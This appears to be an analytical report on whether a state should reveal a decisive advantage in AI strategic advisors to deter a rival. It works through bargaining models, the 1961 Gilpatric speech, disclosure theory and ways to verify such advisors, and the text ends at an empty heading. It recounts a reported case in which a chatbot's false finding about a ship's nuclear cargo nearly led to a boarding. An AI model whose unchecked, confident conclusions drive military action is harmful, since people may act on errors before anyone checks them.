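# Revealing a Decisive AI Advisor Advantage to Deter Rivals

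## What an AI advisor advantage is and why hidden strength can lead to war

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from fighting by making it expect to do badly, so strength deters only an opponent that knows about it. But much military strength works best against an enemy that does not understand it, and governments have long had to choose how much of theirs to show. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends that choice to the quality of the advice leaders act on, which is hard to see from outside in any case.

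Suppose two neighbouring states claim the same valley on their border, and their armies are about equal. One state has spent some years building AI systems that forecast what the other will do and draft plans against it. In its secret exercises, the side with those systems now wins about four times in five, so its government demands most of the valley. The other government counts the same number of tanks as last year, assumes the demand is a bluff, and offers a little more than half. Both then prepare for a war that might have been prevented if the second government had seen the exercise records. But its generals could also learn from the records which of their habits the systems exploit, and drop those habits. Or they could conclude that the gap will be even wider in two years, and attack while they have a chance.

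### Advice as a source of strength

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends strategy to leaders by forecasting events, drafting plans or suggesting negotiating moves. People still make the decisions, so a drone that picks its own target is not an AI advisor. When one state has better AI advisors than its rival, its advisor advantage is what it gains from them in war or bargaining. The advantage is decisive if it is large enough to change who would probably win a war, or to let the state dictate a settlement. The state with the better advisors is called the leading state, and the state it wants to deter is called the rival.

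In the valley, the leading state would learn from better forecasts which brigades the rival will move first, how long its reserves need to arrive and whether its ally will join in. A war plan based on those forecasts would put the leading state's troops where the rival is late or has few troops. Both the forecasts and the plan raise the leading state's chance of winning without extra soldiers. Advice on negotiation doesn't change that chance, but it helps the leading state estimate the most that the rival would give up to avoid a war. Better bargaining only gets the leading state a larger share from the same set of possible deals, while a better chance of winning creates a danger of war because the state can refuse deals it would once have accepted.

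### Advisory systems in 2026

Armed forces already buy language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for parts of this work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of such models in military decision-making, lists several American systems from late 2024. They include Scale AI's Defense Llama, meant for strategic planning, analysing adversaries and drafting courses of action (the plans a commander chooses from), and Anthropic's Claude, which runs on a cloud for classified use. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, is meant for more routine work. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, puts its users at 1.5 million, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* gives its advertised uses as research, formatting documents and analysing video or imagery.

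*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* adapted a commercial platform, Palantir's AIP, to draft courses of action for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, and tested it on scenarios that senior military professionals had written. The adapted platform showed promise in producing effective plans for specific scenarios, but it had trouble interpreting data and its outputs were inconsistent.

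China's army has a particular reason to want machine advice because it has not fought a major war since 1979. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025), an American think tank, describes how the army has turned to AI wargames, predictive models and algorithmic war planning as a substitute for combat experience. According to an August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the army's official newspaper regularly says that machines may draft options but authority and responsibility stay with the human commander.

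The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, has built a "digital chief of staff" that fits this description, and the press reported on it in April 2026. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian news report, describes an agent for battalion command that combines language models with live battlefield data and looks for the unknowns that a mission's outcome depends on. In a simulated beach landing, it detected that information about the enemy's reserves was missing and recommended sending reconnaissance units to find them. The developers tested it against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service.

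It is less clear what that contest established. CW Pakistan reports that the command team acted 43 percent faster than before, while The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI decided 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. According to DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, a Turkish account, the developers acknowledge that the agent lacks a reference point when a commander has no record of past decisions, and that its training covers only beach operations. The accounts that name a source rely on the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper whose reporting also calls for some caution. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that a January 2024 story in the newspaper misrepresented a Chinese journal paper on military AI. Even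 if the reported results are accurate, speed and recall in one simulation do not establish a better chance of winning a war.

An episode from the spring of 2026 concerns the other half of the definition, the people who decide. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, for CNN) describes how the American military, during its war with Iran, received an alarming intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* relays the details. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to format the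 finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, points out that all this happened under direct human supervision. His headline is stronger than the evidence, which comes from unnamed sources. One of them said that the report "almost started a war", but the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used or what the ship was carrying. The chatbot was assessing a cargo, a much smaller task than recommending a strategy. Still, the case is a fair warning that human supervision does not guarantee a check on the machine. None of these accounts describes a decisive advisor advantage, which remains a supposition about where such systems may lead.

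### Why states fight when they could settle

War destroys lives and money, and the two sides usually end it by accepting some division of what they fought over. They could have agreed on the same division beforehand and avoided the losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that understand this still fight. He showed that a peaceful settlement both sides prefer to fighting exists whenever they agree on each side's odds of winning, neither likes to gamble, and they can split the disputed thing or pay each other for it. The bargaining range is the set of all such settlements.

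Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments can fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war. One is private information, which is what a side knows about its own strength or will that the other does not. Governments could easily solve this by sharing the information if they had no motive to misrepresent it. But a weak state gains by appearing strong. A well-known story has the Soviet air force flying the same planes past a parade several times to make the fleet look larger. A strong state may understate its strength so that the enemy does not prepare against it. Each government knows that the other has these motives, so neither can take the other's word.

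The other is a commitment problem. Even when both sides have all the relevant information, a deal can fail because both expect that one of them will later be able to break it, and no court can hold a sovereign state to its promise. Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a holy site, but thought them a less convincing cause of war because states can usually offer something else in exchange.

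### The valley in numbers

A small example, with numbers invented for this report, makes the first of these mechanisms precise. The valley is worth 1 to each side, and a war would cost each side 0.1. Without better advisors, the leading state wins a war with probability 0.5, and the winner takes the whole valley. The leading state therefore expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, and it accepts any settlement that gives it at least that much. The rival also expects 0.4 from a war, so it will give up at most 0.6. Any share for the leading state between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

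If AI advisors raise the leading state's chance of winning to 0.8, war is worth 0.7 to it and 0.1 to the rival, and the bargaining range moves up to shares between 0.7 and 0.9. The range is as wide as before, because its width is the sum of what each side would lose by fighting. An advantage that both sides know about therefore changes how they would divide the stakes, but leaves just as much room for a peaceful deal.

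| Situation | Least the leading state accepts | Most the rival concedes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better advisors | 0.4 | 0.6 | Room for a deal |
| Better advisors, and the rival knows | 0.7 | 0.9 | Room for a deal |
| Better advisors, and the rival still believes in 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | War |

In the last row, the rival offers at most 0.6 and the leading state wants at least 0.7, so they fight. The rival expected 0.4 from war, but on average war gives it 0.1 and the leading state 0.7. A settlement that gave the rival 0.25 and the leading state 0.75 would have been better for both.

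A small hidden advantage can still leave room for a deal, but a decisive one may not. Had the advisors raised the leading state's chance of winning only to 0.65, that state would have asked for at least 0.55. The rival was willing to give up to 0.6, so it could have agreed without learning the reason for the demand. No deal is acceptable to both sides when the leading state's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the rival's estimate by more than their combined costs of war, which are 0.2 in the example.

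The leading state can't prove its strength just by announcing that its chance of winning is 0.8. If the rival believed such announcements, a state with even odds would make the same one and get at least 0.7, when it would get at most 0.6 by telling the truth. Turning down an offer of 0.6 doesn't prove strength either, since a bluffer might also turn it down.

The gap also opens when the leading state overestimates its own strength. If its advisors have persuaded it that it would win four wars in five and the true odds are even, it still holds out for 0.7 and the rival still offers 0.6, but this time the rival is right about the odds. The case of the Chinese ship shows that an armed force can act on a confident machine-made finding before anyone has checked it. Showing the supposed advantage to the rival would either convince the rival of the same mistake or expose it.

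Commitment problems arise when the balance of power is expected to change. Suppose the advisors are still in development and the odds are even today, but both sides know the odds will shift. The two governments could split the valley in half this year. But once the leading state's chance of winning reaches 0.8, it can demand at least 0.7 of the valley, and nothing it signs now will stop it. The political scientist Robert Powell traced wars caused by commitment problems to large and rapid shifts in power. The rival would need restraint from the leading state, meaning believable limits on using the advantage to threaten the rival's survival, but it is difficult to make such limits believable.

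### Why an advisor is harder to show than a tank

Satellites can count tanks, and foreign officers can see what a tank does at a firing range, but a satellite can show at most an AI advisor's data centre and power supply, which do not reveal how good the software is. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, there is too little systematic and reliable information to measure accurately even how far China's forces have integrated AI. Judging the quality of an AI advisor's advice from outside must be even harder.

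Results are also weak evidence. A rival can see good advice only through the decisions leaders make, and leaders who decide well may have been lucky or may have ignored the AI. A state with even odds wins half its clashes on average, so a rival learns little from a single victory. A defence planner who read about the NUDT agent in the press could not be sure what the 43 percent refers to, let alone how well the agent would perform on a real beach.

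Revealing an AI advisor's advantage can also reduce it. A tank is just as useful after the rival's military attaché has seen it, but a forecast that the rival will bring up its reserves by the northern road loses its value once the rival has read it, because the rival will send them by the southern road instead. Brendan Green and Austin Long, two scholars of military strategy, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for those that lose much of their effect once the adversary understands them. An AI advisor is at least partly a clandestine capability, though some of what it offers may survive exposure. For example, a rival that learns how fast the other side can plan does not become any faster at planning as a result. Leakage is the part of the advantage that the leading state loses because a demonstration helps the rival counter or copy it.

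### What the leading state can choose to show

The most open option is full disclosure, in which the leading state gives the rival enough evidence to establish how large the advantage is and how the advisors produce it. In the valley, the leading state might let the rival's officers question the system and read the records of the exercises. In a partial demonstration, the leading state gives evidence of what its advisors achieve but hides how they achieve it. For example, it could give the rival a sealed forecast of the rival's own manoeuvres, to be opened after the manoeuvres end.

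Under ambiguity, the leading state lets its rival suspect an advantage but neither confirms nor denies it. For example, its ministers decline to comment when a newspaper writes about the exercises. Under concealment, the state tries to keep the rival from suspecting anything, so it holds the exercises in secret and does not mention the systems in its budget. A government does not entirely control which of these results. A single leak can turn concealment into ambiguity, and a rival that distrusts a sincere full disclosure may learn no more from it than from a hint.

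All four can affect whether the rival attacks first, which it may do for two different reasons. A preventive strike is meant to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later, so the rival might attack this year if it expects much worse odds in three years. A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, for example because it thinks the leading state's troops will cross the border tomorrow. Proof that those troops are still in barracks may calm a government that is tempted to pre-empt, but it won't reassure one that fears the balance of power three years from now.

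## How revealing the advantage can prevent a war

The leading state in the valley cannot prove its strength by announcing it, but suppose it has evidence that the rival takes seriously. (Whether a rival would is a separate problem.) The rival revises its belief about the leading state's strength and reassesses what a war would bring. If the prospect is now bad enough, it offers more of the valley or drops a demand it was about to make. The evidence prevents a war only if the rival makes such a concession, and its belief can change a good deal without leading to one.

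### How much belief is enough

So far the rival has been either unaware of the advantage or sure of it, but most governments would be somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that the rival assigns to the advantage being real. The rival makes one final offer, and the leading state, which knows whether it has the advantage, either accepts or goes to war. As before, it accepts 0.4 without the advantage but holds out for 0.7 with it. The rival has no reason to offer any other amount. If it offers something in between, it gives up more than 0.4 and a state with the advantage still refuses. If it offers more than 0.7, it gives up more land than it needs to.

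| The rival's final offer | If there is no advantage | If the advantage is real | The rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Peace, and the rival keeps 0.6 | War, worth 0.1 to the rival | 0.6 − 0.5q |
| 0.7 | Peace, and the rival keeps 0.3 | Peace, and the rival keeps 0.3 | 0.3 |

The low offer is worth 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q, or 0.6 − 0.5q, to the rival on average. If q is below 0.6, this is greater than 0.3, so the rival makes the low offer and risks war. At q = 0.5, for example, the low offer is worth 0.35 on average. War would be worth only 0.25 to the rival at that belief, so it would rather give up 0.7 than fight. It still makes the low offer because it has an even chance of having to do neither.

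Deterrence therefore requires the rival to be confident enough, but not certain, that the leading state has the advisors. A rival that puts the probability at 0.65 makes the same offer as one that puts it at 1, so showing it more evidence has no further effect. Suppose the rival starts at 0.3, and the leading state gives it a sealed forecast of the rival's own manoeuvres, which turns out to be right. Suppose also that a state with the advisors gets such forecasts right 80 percent of the time and a state without them 20 percent of the time. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the rival's new belief is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, which is just enough to deter it. A rival that started at 0.2 would only reach 0.5 and would still make the low offer, so the leading state would have given away information without preventing the war.

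The threshold of 0.6 depends on the size of the advantage and the cost of war. If the leading state is weak, the rival saves 0.3 by offering 0.4 instead of 0.7, which is the amount by which the advisors would have raised the leading state's chance of winning. If the leading state is strong, the rival loses 0.2 by making the lower offer, which is the two sides' combined cost of war. If d is the first amount and c is the second, the rival gambles whenever q is below d / (d + c). With a bigger advantage, the rival must be more confident that the leading state is strong before it is deterred, because it has to concede more to avoid the risk of war. The threshold would be about 0.43 if the advisors raised the chance of winning only to 0.65, or if the advantage stayed at 0.8 but the war cost each side 0.2.

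The rival in this example is indifferent to risk. According to *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, states on average become more prudent when they are less sure how a war would turn out. A government that reacts this way would concede at a lower q.

The same numbers apply to a rival considering whether to start a crisis. Suppose the leading state already holds 0.7 of the valley. The rival can accept this and keep 0.3, or it can issue an ultimatum for another 0.3, which only a state without the advantage would hand over. The rival issues the ultimatum only if it thinks the probability that the leading state has the advantage is below 0.6.

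### Who gains from the disclosure

If the advantage is real and the rival starts at 0.3, silence leads to a war worth 0.1 to the rival, while convincing evidence leads to a settlement that leaves it 0.3. The rival is 0.2 better off with the disclosure, though it may not welcome it, since it was hoping to keep 0.6.

The leading state gains nothing by settling, since it expects 0.7 from the war and gets 0.7 from the settlement. The rival gets the whole benefit of avoiding war because it made the final offer. If the leading state could hold out for 0.75, it would have a reason to show its evidence. Otherwise, any disadvantage to showing it would be a reason to keep quiet, even though the result is a war that both states could have avoided.

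### When a convinced rival still fights

The leading state may have misjudged how much the rival cares about the valley. If the valley is worth twice as much to the rival as the leading state supposed, and war would do the rival no more harm than before, the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.67. The correct forecast, which brought the rival's confidence in the advantage to 0.63, is then not enough. More evidence would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with a government that expects to fall if it signs away most of the valley without a fight. Suppose its ministers count that humiliation as a loss of 0.25 but see no such humiliation in losing a war. A settlement at 0.7 is then worth 0.05 to them and a war 0.1, so they fight even when they are certain of the leading state's advantage.

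Even if disclosure convinces the rival, it can fail to prevent a war because the leading state may demand too much. A fully convinced rival will give up as much as 0.9, but the leading state doesn't know exactly how much the rival would lose in a war, so it may ask for 0.95 and get a war. Or it may take 0.7 this year and demand more next year. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in treating reassurance as part of any threat that works, because the adversary has to believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. A rival that expects further demands whatever it concedes has little reason to concede anything, and it may even prefer to strike before the leading state grows stronger.

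### Why states keep each other guessing

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, uses historical examples to argue that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without sacrificing much. If so, it is puzzling that uncertainty about strength would ever cause a war.

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows how states can themselves create the uncertainty about their strength that can lead to war. Most models of the problem assume that one side has a secret from the start, but here neither side does. Two states first invest in their armed forces and then bargain, and if the bargaining fails they fight a war whose outcome depends on what they invested. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates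 a risk of war.

This can happen in a version of the valley that is simpler than their models. Suppose the AI advisors cost 0.06 to build, and the rival cannot see whether the leading state has built them. If the rival were sure the advisors existed, it would offer 0.7, and the leading state could collect that without building them, saving the 0.06. If the rival were sure they did not exist, it would offer 0.4, and the leading state would do better to build them and fight. The rival therefore cannot be sure of either choice, because the leading state would gain by making the other one.

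In the only stable outcome, both states randomize. The leading state builds the advisors with probability 0.6, which leaves the rival indifferent between its two offers, and the rival offers 0.7 with probability 0.8. The leading state's expected payoff is then 0.64 whether it builds or not. War breaks out when it has built the advisors and the rival makes the low offer, which happens 12 percent of the time. A state that always built the advisors and always showed them would also get 0.64, so even slight leakage would make it prefer secrecy.

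Meirowitz and Sartori point out that their result would explain why states spend so heavily on military secrecy and why they so often disagree about who is stronger. Both facts have other explanations, such as the need to protect clandestine capabilities. The models show that rational states could create this danger for themselves, but not how many wars have started that way.

### A wargame on knowing the rival's AI

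At least one experiment has tested whether knowing about an opponent's AI changes what officials do. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran two tabletop games in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance. They told only one group how far the opponent had integrated AI into its national security institutions.

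In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military moves and economic pressure. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' choices, and more than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure. Their discussions differed somewhat. The group without the information made more use of diplomacy, and its members thought that a shared understanding of both sides' AI would make the crisis more stable.

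These games do not establish that disclosure makes no difference. With 29 players, only a large effect would have been visible. The organisers had also scripted the opponent to escalate whatever the players did, so the games could not show whether knowledge prevents a war. And the informed players learned how widely the opponent used AI, not that they would lose four wars in five. A government whose belief moves from 0.2 to 0.4 in the valley would also keep behaving as before.

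### The Gilpatric speech of October 1961

The Cold War offers a case with higher stakes. Gilpatric (1961) delivered *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense* to the Business Council, a group of American executives, at Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. For several years, American politicians and journalists had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy had campaigned on it in 1960. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Kennedy in Vienna that he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have given the East German government control over Western access to West Berlin.

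According to excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, Gilpatric answered that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers able to reach the Soviet Union, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, counting short-range ones. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. An enemy that provoked the use of those forces would be committing "an act of self-destruction". Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text.

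In *MAD, not Marx* (2018), the historians Craig and Radchenko, working from Soviet archives, find that Khrushchev knew better than anyone that the missile gap was false and the United States was far ahead. So the speech may not have corrected a rival's underestimate, although it looks like it did and Kennedy seems to have seen it that way. Fred Kempe, the president of the Atlantic Council, writes in the organisation's article *Berlin 1961* that Kennedy reckoned Khrushchev had little insight into American capabilities.

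Khrushchev could learn from the speech that Washington now knew the true balance too. In a letter held by the National Library of Medicine, a writer at Columbia University's School of International Affairs sums up the message as "we know what you have". The writer adds that American officials backed up the speech with detailed briefings to NATO governments, some of which they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. As long as the Americans misjudged the balance, Khrushchev could hope that they would give way over Berlin. The speech was meant to end that hope, so it tests a mechanism similar to the one in the valley, except that it exposed a weak side's bluff rather than making a strong side's strength known.

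It is hard to credit the speech with ending the Berlin ultimatum, because Khrushchev formally withdrew the 31 December deadline on 17 October, in his report to the Soviet party congress, four days before Gilpatric spoke. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) for 20 October says he probably wanted to meet Western objections to negotiating under threat. The CIA also thought he was confident that he could still get concessions on West Berlin. On 12 October, the CIA (1961) had already noted Soviet hints that the treaty could come with guarantees of Western access to the city.

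Earlier American disclosures may already have influenced Khrushchev. Gilpatric told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that his Hot Springs speech was the last in a series in which he, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Paul Nitze, another Pentagon official, had begun to reveal that the United States was ahead. The Spectator's *The Other Conference* (1961), a comment printed in London the day before that speech, already described Khrushchev as fairly reassuring on Berlin and credited the West's firm line. But a firm line shows resolve, which could have impressed him without any news about missiles.

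The Berlin Wall is another possible reason Khrushchev didn't renew the ultimatum. East Germany had closed the border on 13 August, which stopped the flight of its skilled workers to the West. Craig and Radchenko report from the records of the Soviet leadership that in January 1962 Khrushchev was content with the situation in Berlin and thought the West now had more to worry about there than he did. He talked about the peace treaty in less and less concrete terms. The speech may have helped to restrain him, but the Wall explains his behaviour at least as well. The speech also didn't calm things at once. Within a week, American and Soviet tanks were facing each other at a crossing point in Berlin.

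Gilpatric himself claimed little effect for his speech. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said it was meant to convince Moscow that the United States would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade the NATO allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. When the interviewer asked how important the speech had been, he said only that it had made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

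The case is a weak test for another reason. In the valley, a war's value to the rival depends on the odds, but nuclear war offered Khrushchev nothing worth having at any odds. His general staff told him that destroying the United States completely would take 300 intercontinental missiles, far more than he had, but he believed that even one nuclear explosion in an American city would be too many for an American president. Craig and Radchenko argue that his own fear of nuclear war held him back in the same way. If they are right, he had strong reasons for caution regardless of the missile count.

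### The missiles in Cuba

A year later the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and some critics of American policy see a connection. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in *We All Lost the Cold War* (reviewed in Publishers Weekly) that American deterrence by threat did more to provoke the Soviet leaders in 1962 than to restrain them. On this view, a government whose rival has just announced that it is ahead looks for a quick way to catch up.

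Placing missiles in Cuba was a quick way for the Soviet Union to increase the number it could fire at the United States. During the crisis, Garthoff estimated for the American government in *The Military Significance of the Soviet Missile Bases in Cuba* that the Soviet Union had about 75 operational launchers for intercontinental missiles, and that the 36 to 40 shorter-range launchers in Cuba would raise the number of missiles it could fire in a first strike by over 40 percent. The valley example leaves out the possibility that a rival convinced of the other side's advantage gives way for the moment and starts working to change the odds.

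Khrushchev had a strong military reason to send the missiles, but that does not establish that the speech was his motive. A review essay on H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, quotes Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, as recalling that American officials at the time tended to see the missiles as preparation for a showdown over Berlin. If they were right, the speech had not settled even the dispute it was about, but their view fits badly with Khrushchev's contentment in January. Others, drawing on Russian histories, think he mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion.

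Craig and Radchenko put more weight on prestige. Khrushchev resented the American missiles stationed near Soviet borders and thought an equal power was entitled to do the same. Gilpatric's public lecture on Soviet inferiority can only have made that grievance worse, and to that extent it probably did contribute. But Khrushchev had already raised the idea of missiles in Cuba, with the same complaint about American bases, in a letter to Kennedy in April 1961, six months before Gilpatric spoke.

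## Why a rival may not believe the demonstration

The sealed forecast of the rival's manoeuvres raised the rival's belief in the advantage from 0.3 to about 0.63, enough to make the rival give way. That figure is based on the assumption that a state without the advisors gets such forecasts right only 20 percent of the time, which the rival has reason to doubt. A state with even odds gains so much by passing for a strong one that it would pay a good deal for a spy in the rival's general staff who could report where the brigades will go. If a weak state could get the forecast right half the time by such means, a correct forecast would raise the rival's belief only to about 0.41, and the rival would still risk a war.

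*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) contrasts reassurance, in which states try to signal that their goals are compatible, with coercive bargaining, in which they try to exaggerate. A demonstration meant to win concessions is a form of coercive bargaining, so the rival will suspect exaggeration.

### When silence looks like weakness

Suppose the leading state can't forge evidence but can withhold it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this situation in 1981, using sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain in *From Design to Disclosure* that the buyer in these models draws conclusions from both what the seller shows and what the seller leaves out.

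The same argument applies to the valley. Suppose the leading state's chance of winning could be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and the rival thinks all four are equally likely. The leading state can prove its true chance at no cost. When the two sides settle, they split the difference, so the leading state's share equals the rival's estimate of that state's chance of winning.

If no state proved anything, the rival would go by the average, 0.65. A state at 0.8 can get 0.7 by fighting and 0.8 by proving its strength, so it offers proof. The rival then knows that a silent state isn't at 0.8, and the average of the other three figures is 0.6. A state at 0.7 now gains by proving its strength too, which lowers the average for silent states to 0.55, so a state at 0.6 does the same. Only a state at 0.5 has nothing to gain from proof, so the rival can infer its strength from its silence. Economists call this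 process unravelling. If it worked for AI advisors, a government that kept its exercise records secret would in effect be admitting that they were disappointing.

Unravelling stops early when proving strength lowers a state's payoff. Suppose proof lowers the leading state's payoff by 0.07, perhaps because the rival learns something useful from it. A state at 0.8 still prefers proof to war (0.73 against 0.7), and so does a state at 0.7 (0.63 against 0.6). But a state at 0.6 does better by keeping quiet (0.55) than by proving its strength (0.53). If the loss from proof were above 0.1, even a state at 0.8 would rather fight than prove anything, and its silence would look just like a weak state's.

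It also stops when the rival can't tell whether there is any proof to show. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argues that managers hold back information that would move their company's share price without affecting its later earnings, such as earnings forecasts, because investors don't know whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Suppose the rival puts the probability that the leading state has the advantage at 0.8, and a state with the advantage shows proof whenever it has any. If such a state has proof 90 percent of the time, silence lowers the rival's estimate to 0.29. If it has proof only 50 percent of the time, silence lowers the estimate to 0.67, still above the 0.6 at which the rival gives way. A state with no advisors can then say nothing and get 0.7 of the valley.

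Both obstacles are likely to be serious for AI advisors. The builders of an AI advisor may have only results from exercises they designed themselves, which would convince nobody abroad, whereas a tank's manufacturer has results from the firing range. A minister who refuses to release the records may therefore be hiding bad results, protecting good ones, or avoiding the embarrassment of admitting that he has none an outsider could check.

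Even if the leading state could easily prove its advantage, it may not do so when the rival makes the final offer, because a settlement would then bring it no more than war would. Ali and colleagues study cases of this kind, such as a buyer who could prove to a monopolist how much she values a product but would then be charged that full amount. They find that a wide range of outcomes can be stable, from full disclosure to none.

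A state can even gain by being vague about its strength. Suppose a state whose strength is 0.7 proves only that its strength is at least 0.7, and the rival thinks 0.7 and 0.8 are equally likely. The rival offers 0.7 of the valley, because a lower offer risks war if the state's strength is 0.8. If the state had proved its exact strength, the rival would have offered 0.6.

### A demonstration chosen by a better strategist

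True evidence can mislead when one side selects it. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) includes the example of a salesman with a chart showing that a particular furnace costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be correct, but the buyer should still wonder which charts the salesman didn't show. The rival faces a worse version of this problem, because the leading state is trying to prove its skill at strategy, and strategy includes choosing what an opponent sees. The better the advisors are, the more likely they picked this demonstration for its effect on the rival. A sensible rival therefore gives the evidence less weight, which one could call a manipulation discount.

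There is a limit to how much a rival can discount the demonstration. If it suspects that a highly capable AI staged the demonstration, it has already granted that the leading state has a highly capable AI. It can still doubt that the AI is good at war. Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance that the leading state has advisors that would win a war, a 20 percent chance that it has advisors that are good only at staging demonstrations, and a 50 percent chance that it has no special advisors. A state with either kind of special advisor would succeed in the demonstration 80 percent of the time, and a state with neither would succeed 20 percent of the time. After a success, the rival is 80 percent sure that the leading state has special advisors of some kind, but only 48 percent sure that they would win a war, so it makes the low offer.

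Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) show in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* how one player can steer another without lying. In their simplest example, the first player goes left or right and the second player then chooses a reply. Depending on the reply, the first player gets 0 or 2 from going left and 1 or 3 from going right. The first player is cautious and compares the worst cases, so it goes right, and the game ends with 3 for the first player and 2 for the second. But suppose the second player truthfully announces beforehand that it would answer a move to the left with the reply worth 2 to the first player. Left now guarantees 2 and right only 1, so the first player goes left. The true announcement lowers the first player's payoff from 3 to 2 and raises the second player's from 2 to 3.

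The same method works in long games. If each player makes ten two-way choices, the game can end in about a million ways, and the second player needs at most ten announcements to bring about any ending the method can reach. The method can't reach some endings, because ruling out a reply helps only if that reply was the first player's worst case.

This setting differs greatly from a border dispute. The announcements are about future moves, not strength, and the cautious player never asks why the other is being so helpful, though any foreign ministry would. The second player also has to know exactly how the first one makes decisions, but AI advisors might make that possible, since they are meant to forecast a rival's decisions.

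### What different proofs would establish

To account for possible trickery, a rival needs to know what each kind of evidence would show if it were genuine, and how a state without the advisors might produce the same evidence.

| Proof | What a success would establish | How a weak state could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecast, opened after the event | The state made this forecast beforehand and has not changed it | Steal the answer, or seal many forecasts and open only the right one |
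| Match in a game or war game | Better play under the rules of that game | Propose a scenario it has rehearsed, or rules that suit it |
| Questioning by the rival's officers | Good answers to questions the officers can check | Hide a team of human experts behind the screen |
| Readiness to fight under a handicap | Confidence in winning all the same | Run the risk and hope that the rival gives way |

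The sealed envelope has a digital counterpart, which cryptographers call a commitment scheme. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines it as a two-step process. The sender first transmits a string that fixes a message without giving the receiver any information about it, and later opens the message in a way that guarantees it is the original. This prevents the leading state from rewriting a forecast, but not from making many forecasts and revealing only the correct one. For ten yes-or-no questions about the manoeuvres, it could post a commitment to each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers on a different anonymous web page. The rival can block this by accepting only one forecast, or by agreeing on a series in advance and insisting that the leading state open every one.

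It is harder to rule out that a correct forecast came from spies. If the rival's staff has already planned the manoeuvres, someone can steal the plan. If the rival picks the route by rolling dice, no one can steal it beforehand, but an AI advisor can't work it out either. A better test would be to invent an emergency on the morning of the exercise and ask for a forecast of how the rival's commanders will react, since spies can't steal a decision that the commanders haven't yet made.

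A match is difficult to fake if the rival's own officers play in it and bring the scenario, but the rival may not know what a loss implies about a real war. The designers of a simulation decide how much a surprise on the flank is worth, and its value in a real battle may be different. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, makes a similar complaint about the tests that AI developers use, because he sees no obvious way to turn a percentage of questions answered correctly into a percentage chance of victory. The Chinese "digital chief of staff" earned its reported results in simulated beach landings, so a neighbour with a land border can learn little from them.

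The rival's officers can choose what to ask the system, but they can check only the answers they already know or will soon find out. They can't check its answer to the question that interests them most, which is how it would beat them, and the leading state won't want it to answer that anyway. They also don't know whether the system they are questioning is the one the government uses. Even an honest demonstration of the right system doesn't show whether the government's leaders will follow its advice, and if they ignore it, the system gives them no advantage in war.

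### Fighting under a handicap

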